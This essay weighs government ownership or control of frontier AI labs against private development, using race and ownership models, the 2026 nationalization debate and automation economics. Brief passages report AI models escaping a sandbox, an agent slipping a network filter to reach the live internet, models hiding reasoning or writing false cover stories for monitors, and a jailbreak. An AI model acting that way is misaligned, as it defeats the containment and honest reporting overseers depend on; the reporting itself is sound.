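# Public ownership or private development of advanced AI: the case for government control

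## What public control of advanced AI would mean

Public control of advanced AI means that a government, rather than private companies, owns or closely directs the most capable AI systems. Private companies build and run nearly all of these systems today. The strongest form of public control is nationalization, the transfer of a company or a whole industry from private to state ownership and control. Weaker forms include a public fund that holds shares in AI companies, or a law that requires companies to get permission before they release a new system. People in the debate sometimes call all of these "nationalization", which can cause misunderstanding because they give a government quite different powers.

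### The systems and the companies behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions differ in detail. Kannegieter (2024), for example, tied the term to complex knowledge work in *AI Timelines and National Security*. An AI worker is an AI system that does all or most of a job, so that an employer can use it in place of a person. It can be less capable than AGI, so a firm could fill its accounts department with AI workers before anybody had built AGI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear.

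Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the computing power, in chips and data centres, used to train and run models. For a government that wants control, weights are harder to protect from theft than data centres because they are a file that a thief can carry out of the building.

A handful of American companies build most frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini; Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. According to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind and give comparable models away for free.

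Google and Meta pay for AI out of much larger businesses, and stock-market investors own their parent companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have little business besides AI. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of its shares, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, and past and present staff and other investors held the remaining 47% (OpenAI, *Our structure*). OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Anthropic listed first, on November 19, 2026, when Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell Claude to their cloud customers and sell competing models.

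### The right to the income and the right to decide

The owner of a company normally has a right to income, meaning a share of the profits and of any rise in the company's value, and a right to make decisions. Laws and contracts settle some decisions in advance, but not all, because nobody who drafts a contract foresees everything. A contract can fix how many chips a cloud provider will deliver in 2028, but it probably won't specify who decides what to do with a model that surprises its developers by being good at hacking banks. Economists call the right to make these remaining decisions residual control, and in economic theory it is what ownership confers.

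The AI companies have already separated the right to control a company from the right to its profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a single "Class F" share that belongs to a company set up by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on the profits. Amazon and Google hold "Class N" shares, which carry a full claim on the profits but no vote. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the majority of the board. The extent of the trust's power is open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

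The OpenAI Foundation appoints every member of the operating company's board and can replace any of them at any time, although its stake at the reorganization was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

A government can split the rights in the same way. Taxing the companies or taking shares like Amazon's would give it income without control. It can get control alone by requiring permits by law or holding a special share like the founders'. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law from 1950, also lets the president direct private production for national defence without owning any part of the producer.

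### Five arrangements and one decision

Proposals for public control mostly fall under one of five arrangements, which run here from the least state involvement to the most.

| Arrangement | Who receives the profits | Who has residual control |
|---|---|---|
| Private, with light rules | Private shareholders, after ordinary taxes | The company |
| Heavy regulation | Private shareholders, after ordinary taxes | The company, except for major steps that need a permit |
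| Minority public stake | Mostly private shareholders; the state in proportion to its shares | The company; the state has a minority of the votes or none |
| Controlling public stake | The state and private shareholders, in proportion | The state, through the board |
| State-run monopoly | The state | The state |

Suppose a lab has just trained a model that can find and exploit software flaws as well as an elite team of state hackers can. Defenders could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and attackers could use it to break in before those flaws are fixed. Someone has to decide whether to sell the model to everyone, lend it to selected defenders or withhold it.

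Under light rules, a private company makes this decision itself. Anthropic faced nearly the same decision in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access only to a set group of organizations that could use the model to patch their software, as Masnick (2026) recounts in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, and a less patient rival with a similar model could have chosen differently.

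Heavy regulation means that a private company needs government permission for major steps, such as training or releasing a model. To release a model, the lab would apply for a permit, and the regulator would study the test results and then approve the release, refuse it, or approve it for certain customers only. Under a permit rule alone, the regulator could not make the lab release a model it wanted to hold back, or tell it what to build next.

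In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a release without owning any shares in the developer. Days after Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration imposed export controls on them, the kind of restriction that governments place on weapons, and Anthropic shut off access. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and Masnick reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the government. The controls were a cruder tool than a permit system because they came after the release. Within days, more than thirty people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions on the model, citing international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks, according to Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free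 Anthropic's AI model*.

A government with a minority stake in a lab, say 5% of the shares, and no new regulatory powers could not block a model's release on its own. If its shares carried votes, it could vote against the release but would be outvoted. If they didn't, it could only try to persuade the chief executive. The Treasury would earn a little if the model sold well. A minority stake therefore gives the state less power over releases than heavy regulation does, even though it involves some ownership. A government that wants both the money and the veto has to combine a stake with regulation.

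A controlling public stake lets the government elect the company's board. That board can tell management to hold back a model that can hack, sell it, or give it to the country's own cyber-defence agencies, without needing a law that anticipates the case. The remaining private shareholders bear part of the lost profit if the board gives up a profitable product.

The number of shares needed for control depends on the company. At Anthropic, a public fund that bought half of the ordinary voting shares would have only about a quarter of the votes on general matters, because the founders' share carries 50.1% of them. The fund would also have no say in choosing the majority of the board, which the trust selects. To control the company, the government would have to change the charter or pass a law overriding it.

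In a state-run monopoly, the question of release may hardly come up. One public organization develops all the country's frontier models, so no other lab there can make a different choice. Officials decide who may use the hacking model, and they could reserve it for the military and the intelligence services for as long as they liked. Most people picture this arrangement when they hear of a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Such an organization is usually called a single project, meaning one state-led body that takes over the frontier AI development of a country or an alliance.

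Public ownership can coexist with private development. Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies while leaving other private labs in business. They would split each company in two, running research and products like the US national laboratories and data centres like a public water or electricity utility. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs alongside private companies.

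### A government project or soft nationalization

The best-known forecast of a single project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the US will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The claim is mainly about what will happen, but the chapter also argues at length that nothing else would work.

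In the forecast, AI revenues and abilities keep growing, and by 2027 or 2028 AI workers ("drop-in remote workers") begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely. Along the way, a model demonstrates frightening abilities, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems on its own. The US government may also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. The mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

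Aschenbrenner expected all of this to happen late and clumsily, citing the history of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt went out in 1939. After months of waiting, the physicist Enrico Fermi got about $6,000 for early research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

Aschenbrenner thought the project could stop short of literal nationalization. The labs might merge more or less "voluntarily" in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

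Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, responded later in 2024 that it expected the US government to gain control over private AI companies gradually, rather than through a consolidated government project. It proposed the term "soft nationalization" for this process, in which the government uses more policy levers as its national security concerns grow. The group identified thirteen sets of levers. Some concern management, from closer monitoring of the labs to government direction of their daily work. Others limit what the labs may develop, whom they may serve and how much compute they may use. Security levers include vetting staff, classifying research and setting cybersecurity standards, while financial levers include government shareholdings and special taxes on profits. Each set ranges from mild to severe measures, and the group expected the line between regulation and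 nationalization to blur as the government adopted more severe ones.

Its researchers thought full nationalization unlikely for several reasons. American policymakers generally believe in private competition and have been handing work to the private sector since the 1980s, so a takeover would require a massive change of ideology. The companies are also enormous. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion at the time, and the chipmaker Nvidia about $3 trillion. Taking over only their AI labs would be more plausible, but the labs are so closely integrated with their parent companies that separating them would severely damage business plans and share prices and start a long legal and political fight.

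The main reason concerned the government's motive. The government wants certain kinds of control, chiefly over uses that affect national security, and the researchers thought it could nearly always get them through some combination of measures short of ownership. They saw full nationalization as a last resort. In one of their invented scenarios, the government buys a biotech startup outright in 2035 because its virus-modelling software has made bioweapons easy to design.

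### The talk of 2026

For almost two years, only specialists discussed this. The discussion became public in early 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic during a contract dispute. *Fortune*'s AI editor, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, called the threatened order "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production. Futurism reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted he had thought about nationalization and said it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

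In April, *The Atlantic*'s "What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?" reported that the announcement of Mythos Preview had revived talk of the DPA inside the administration, and that several senators had proposed over the previous year that federal agencies study "potential nationalization". The article considered a complete takeover very unlikely and more federal oversight likely. Convergence Analysis had earlier reached roughly the same conclusion.

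By June the debate had turned to government ownership of shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on the companies, payable in stock. On June 5 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times's *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Such stakes had precedents, because his administration had already taken holdings in the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries and in US Steel, as Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* notes. In the same week Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI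 czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was floating a plan for the leading AI companies to give a smaller stake, 5% of their equity, to US sovereign wealth funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens.

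Calls for full public ownership continued through the autumn, though supporters disagreed about timing and terms. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in August that the state should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets stopped supporting them, with no golden parachutes for executives or investors. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who sees the companies as a danger that is becoming embedded in the security state, wanted to expropriate them and suggested $20 and bus fare as compensation in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026).

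## Why private developers may accept too much risk

A company that releases a dangerous AI model keeps the revenue but pays for only part of any damage the model causes. Economists call damage to outsiders an external harm, and it is the standard economic reason for not leaving such decisions to private companies.

Suppose an AI company could release its new model now or spend another six months testing it. Releasing it now would earn an extra $5 billion but carry a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $20 trillion of damage, perhaps a wave of cyberattacks that shuts down banks and power grids in several countries. The company is worth $1.75 trillion, and that is the most its shareholders can lose. Because they have limited liability, victims could bankrupt the company but couldn't take the shareholders' other property.

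Early release earns the company $5 billion. It also carries a 0.1% chance that the company loses $1.75 trillion, an expected loss of $1.75 billion, so the company expects to come out $3.25 billion ahead and releases the model. It should have waited, because the expected loss to society is 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion, which is four times what the release earns.

With these invented figures, the company would wait only if the chance of disaster were above about 0.29%, while society would want it to wait at anything above 0.025%. Smaller companies have less to lose, so a startup worth $10 billion would take the same $5 billion at any risk below 50%.

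The example leaves out what customers gain. If early release were worth another $20 billion to them, because the model found flaws in their software before criminals did, releasing it would be right for society too. A company that collects only part of the benefit can be too cautious as well as too reckless. The argument is strongest when the possible damage far exceeds what the company is worth and the public loses little by waiting.

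The example also assumes that everyone in the company cares only about money. The people who run AI labs would suffer in the disaster like everybody else, and several of them have publicly warned about the risks. But competition can lead people to take large risks even when they fear the result.

### Racing against rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

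Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the hostility between teams ("enmity", or e, in the paper). If h is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if h is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × h to it, so it gains εsh/μ. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

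s = μ/(nh)

if μ is smaller than nh. If μ is larger, skill matters so much more than haste that everyone takes full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ set to 1, it comes out as follows.

| | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 0% | 50% |
| 5 teams | 60% | 80% |

These are not forecasts, but they show how quickly safety can fall as rivals become more numerous or more hostile. The risk also rises when teams know their rivals' progress. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close runner-up has to hurry. Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

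Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams build trust, share technology or merge. In their model, a team with no competitors takes full precautions, which is the simplest argument for a single project. But a merger can reduce safety if it makes the remaining teams more hostile to each other. Safety in the model depends on the number of teams multiplied by the hostility between them, so halving the number of teams doesn't help if hostility doubles, as it might if the American labs became a state project racing China's.

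The model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that precautions always slow a team down. Neither is quite true of commercial AI, where several labs sell similar products and customers may prefer one that protects their data. In an essay on whether to centralise Western AGI development, the researchers Davidson and Hadshar pointed out that competition can also cause a "race to the top". Rivals have reason to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. Davidson and Hadshar didn't know which kind of race would prevail for AGI, and they noted that teams inside a single project could still race each other.

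### Savings that no contract forbids

The race model does not distinguish between teams owned by a state and teams owned by shareholders. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) directly examines when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a private contractor, with prisons as its main example.

The prison's manager can put effort into cutting costs and into developing new ideas. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), for instance because cheaper guards are worse at preventing fights. Effort i on new ideas raises quality by β(i), net of the cost of carrying them out. The contract covers neither kind of change, partly because a court couldn't measure them, so the owner, who has residual control, decides whether to make them.

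Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The manager keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in just 1 for the manager personally. A prime mark stands for the gain or damage from one more unit, so c′(e) is the extra saving from a little more cost cutting. The three cases are:

| | Cost cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
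| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval and keeps all the savings. The public bears the resulting damage, b, which the owner doesn't count when deciding how much to cut, so the owner cuts too far. To get paid for better quality, the owner has to bargain with the government, the only buyer. They split the gain evenly, so the owner gets half the value of an improvement and makes too few.

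A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government counts the damage before approving a saving, so b stays in the condition and reckless cuts disappear. But the manager gets only half of λ, the share of an idea's value that the government can't obtain without the person who had it. An irreplaceable manager has a λ of 1. When λ is small, the government can take the idea and hire somebody else to carry it out, so the manager has little reason to come up with one.

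In an invented example that compares the two faults, the saving is 4√e, the damage is 3√e, and the quality gain is 4√i.

| | Effort on cost cuts | Effort on quality | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Private owner | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Public manager, λ = 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 3.19 |
| Public manager, λ = 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The private owner puts sixteen times as much effort into cutting costs as it should. Public ownership is much better if the manager is irreplaceable, but slightly worse than private ownership if the manager is easy to replace (λ = 0.2), because then hardly anything improves. The size of the damage matters just as much. If the damage were only a quarter of the saving, private ownership would yield 5, compared with 4.69 for public ownership with an irreplaceable manager.

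Hart and colleagues proved general conditions under which each form of ownership is better. Private ownership is better when cost cutting does little damage, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public ownership is better when the damage nearly cancels the saving and either quality improvements hardly matter or public managers have almost as much reason to make them as private ones do. In the model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower.

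In an AI lab, the cost cuts would include shortening the tests before a release or monitoring a training run with too few people. The damage could be far greater than the saving. Hart and colleagues excluded that case by assumption, although they remarked that it would be easy to analyse. It favours public ownership, because a government that counts the damage would refuse a cut that a private owner who ignores the damage would make.

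AI safety also depends heavily on new ideas, and the public manager does badly at producing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. AI therefore meets the main condition for public ownership, that cost cutting does great damage, but fails the condition that quality improvements matter little. The case for public ownership then depends on whether a public lab could give its researchers strong reasons to innovate. Schools are in a similar position. Hart and colleagues couldn't rank public and private ownership of schools on their propositions alone, but leaned towards private ownership because parents can compare schools and move their children.

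Customers can't discipline an AI lab in quite that way. They notice if a model writes bad code and can switch to another, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model may never have bought anything from the lab. Since the government isn't a frontier lab's only customer, perhaps nobody pays for precautions that protect strangers. The private lab would then get even less than half of the value of those precautions.

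The paper's discussion of defence offers two possible comparisons for AI. Hart and colleagues favoured private companies for designing weapons, because a contract can state what a weapon must do and innovation is very valuable. They favoured public control of the armed forces, because a government that suspects a general of treason can fire the general at once, but would have to wait for a private army to break its contract, and by then it might be too late. AI is like a weapon if tests can establish that a model is safe. But sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, so tests of a model may be less reliable than tests of a missile.

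*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* also disputes the model's account of public managers. It argues that Hart and colleagues simply assumed these managers were easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives instead to soft budgets, meaning that a government is more willing to cover losses where it has control. On that view, a public lab would need a believable limit on its funding as well as researchers who are hard to replace.

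### How the companies have treated their own commitments

Companies have responded to this problem with voluntary commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause under certain conditions whatever its rivals did, but it dropped those unilateral commitments in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, raised this in November when it organized a public statement against the company. In the race model, a promise to stop alone puts a company at the greatest disadvantage, because its rivals carry on. The change also shows that such a promise does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

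OpenAI, by contrast, paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), as reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

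A second pause followed in September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an AI agent was training on a search task in which it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. On September 20 it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others. Training had resumed by late October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

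The pause is evidence against the cruder claim that companies always choose money over safety, since OpenAI described it as hurting its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It is weaker evidence against the external-harm argument, which holds that companies stop too rarely or too late. OpenAI stopped after the agent had left its training environment, and it alone decided when the repair was good enough. It also had a private interest in the repair, because a model that can leave its training environment may expose company secrets. A harder test would be whether a company pauses when only outsiders benefit.

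Slowing down may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. Earlier that month, OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that short of compute might find other uses for idle training chips.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It called full safety cases, the evidence-based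 arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, "an aspirational north star". The company later proposed mandatory shared limits for every lab, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. Armstrong and colleagues would expect a worried competitor to ask for roughly this.

Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios report of November 24. They said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous and describe employees' fears. The report doesn't show that either company had released a model against its staff's advice, and the models in question were still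 unreleased.

Both companies replied. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The $5 billion example is only about release, but if a model can do damage during training or while staff use it, the company is already exposing other people to risk before release.

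### Liability, regulation and the incentives of officials

Public ownership is unnecessary if a government can make the company bear the full cost of the risk. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, works well when the company can afford to pay for the harm. If the disaster in the example did $1 trillion of damage, the company could compensate everyone, so it would consider the whole loss when deciding whether to take the risk. But no court could make it pay $20 trillion, so liability wouldn't make it consider the full loss from a disaster that large.

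A government could instead charge in advance for the harm that the company would be unable to cover. In the example, a 0.1% chance of $18.25 trillion in unpaid damage comes to $18.25 billion. With the $1.75 billion that the company already expects to lose, it faces the full $20 billion and waits. A regulator could also forbid the release. Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators eventually approve frontier training runs before they begin, which would address the risks that arise before release. Davidson and Hadshar thought regulation could feasibly prevent the worst effects of racing among Western labs, though they granted that good regulation is hard in such a new field.

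All these remedies require someone outside the company to estimate the risk reasonably well. If the regulator thinks the chance of disaster is 0.01% when it is 0.1%, the charge will be about a tenth of what it should be and the company will release the model. Hart and colleagues treated regulation as a kind of contract, with the same gaps. For example, a regulator that requires a safety test can't easily make the people running it curious.

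Their account of a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey shows how a company can exploit such gaps. The operator, ESMOR, won the contract with a low bid that relied partly on low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but ESMOR complied while hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It broke the training requirements and told its guards not to share information with the government officials on site. The officials didn't do all they could to enforce the contract. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

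The same agency would have been in charge if the government had run the centre itself, though supporters of public ownership can still take this as a warning about regulators. Hart and colleagues' main model assumes an official who wants exactly what the public wants, but they drop that assumption later in the paper. Officials who take bribes tend to privatize too much, because a private contract is worth more to the person paying the bribe. Politicians who want to reward public-sector unions privatize too little. Hart and colleagues see lazy officials as a reason against privatization, because a bad contract locks the government in.

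An official who approves a dangerous AI model doesn't pay the $20 trillion either. At worst, the official will probably lose a job or a reputation, which is far less than the company's owners stand to lose. The official doesn't receive the $5 billion, but political pressure can distort the decision instead. Officials will tend to be too cautious if voters would blame the government for a disaster but never notice the benefits of a model it withheld. They may be too reckless if a president has promised to beat a foreign rival to AGI.

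Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a US national project with private development under light rules. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They rated the risk of misuse as low for the national project and high for the private companies, since a central project could keep dangerous models away from more people. They rated the risk of humans losing control of the AI as "High" for both, because they expected the companies to race one another and the national project to set off an arms race. These ratings are only their judgement, but a government that took over the labs and then raced another state would still have a motive to skimp on safety.

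## AI workers and the income they replace

People can lose their income to AI even if it is perfectly safe, which gives a government a separate reason to want control over it. An employer gains by replacing a person with an AI worker once the AI produces the same output for less than the person's wage. The supplier's price is only part of the AI's cost, because somebody may have to check its work and pay for its mistakes. An AI bookkeeper that rents for $6,000 a year but needs $20,000 of checking and makes $5,000 worth of mistakes costs $31,000. A firm would use it to replace a bookkeeper paid $60,000 but not one paid $30,000. People can also accept lower pay to keep their jobs, so cheap AI can reduce wages without replacing anyone.

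### Displacement and new tasks

The standard model of how automation affects workers as a group comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats production as a set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. If people do 60 of them, they earn 60% of all income, and the owners of the machines earn the rest.

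| | Tasks people do | Labour's share of income | Total output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Machines take 10 tasks, output rises 10% | 50 | 50% | 110 | 55 |
| Machines take 10 tasks, output rises 30% | 50 | 50% | 130 | 65 |
| Machines take 10 tasks, output rises 10%, and 10 new tasks for people replace old machine tasks | 60 | 60% | 110 | 66 |

The displacement effect, workers' loss of tasks to machines, always lowers labour's share of income. Cheaper production also raises output, which increases demand for people in the tasks they still do. In this example, output has to rise by 20% before total wages recover. Automation that is barely cheaper than people is the worst kind for workers because it takes their tasks but adds little output. New tasks that people do better than machines have a reinstatement effect, which always raises labour's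 share. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

AI workers could weaken the reinstatement effect further by taking the new tasks too. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argued that a laid-off factory worker can't learn to code if "artificial labor also takes the coding job". In the model, new tasks help workers only where people are better or cheaper than machines. AGI would leave few such mental tasks, though customers might still prefer a human teacher or nurse.

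### Who gets the saving on a $60,000 job

Suppose an AI takes over a job that paid $60,000 a year, and its work needs no checking. The AI company charges the employer $6,000 a year and spends $1,000 running the AI. The same work now costs $59,000 less to produce. Who gets that money depends on how much competition there is.

| | Price of the AI | AI company's margin | Saving for employers and their customers |
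|---|---|---|---|
| The price in the example | $6,000 | $5,000 | $54,000 |
| Several AI companies compete | about $1,000 | about $0 | about $59,000 |
| One AI company has no rivals | just under $60,000 | just under $59,000 | almost nothing |

An employer that pays $6,000 for an AI to replace a $60,000 worker at first keeps the $54,000 difference. If its rivals rent the same AI, they cut their prices to win business, and the $54,000 ends up with customers. An employer with no rivals could keep most of it. Competition among AI companies pushes the price of the AI down towards its running cost, although they must also recover the cost of training to stay in business. An AI company with no competitors could charge nearly the old wage, at least until displaced workers offered to do the job for less.

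The worker loses $60,000 in every row. If the worker finds another job that pays $45,000, the economy still gets the old work, now for $1,000, plus $45,000 of new work, a gain of $44,000. If the worker never works again, the economy produces what it did before and spends $1,000 on running the AI. The $59,000 saving is then only a transfer from the worker to other people.

Before the cost of training the next model, a government that owned the whole AI company would receive only the $5,000 margin from this job, and one with a 5% stake would receive $250. US payroll taxes of 15.3% on the old wage came to $9,180. Even full ownership therefore wouldn't replace the lost tax on this job, let alone the lost wage. Dividends from public shares would be much larger if the company had no serious rivals, but its customers would then pay for them through higher prices.

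### Taxing the gains without owning the company

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. If an AI company's product replaces a worker, the government could therefore lose the tax on that worker's wage years before it collects any tax on the company's profits.

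*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines which taxes would still work as wages shrink. If wages are only 5% of national income, even a 100% tax on them can't raise more than that 5%. The paper concludes that the main tax should move to consumption, with equal payments to everyone so that the system still redistributes from rich to poor. A 25% consumption tax, added to the price, takes a fifth of what people spend, or $12,000 out of $60,000. It collects the same amount whether a bookkeeper, a customer or a shareholder spends the money, so the government doesn't need to know who ends up with it.

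A consumption tax stops working if the money is never spent on consumption. A few owners might have more than they could ever spend and reinvest nearly all of it, or AI systems might direct resources to purposes of their own. For that later stage, Korinek and Lockwood compared AI capital to a growing tree from which society harvests a part each year. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best tax rate is about 11%.

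They also favoured heavy taxes on rents, meaning returns above what makes an investment worthwhile. Much of a lone AI company's $59,000 margin would be rent, and in theory a government could take nearly all of that rent without discouraging investment. In practice, it's hard to distinguish rent from the reward for risky research that happened to succeed. They saw public shareholdings as a kind of insurance, because the shares would pay little if AI stalled and a great deal if it transformed the economy and wage tax revenue collapsed.

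### The employment evidence

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of its client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

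Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, so their employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

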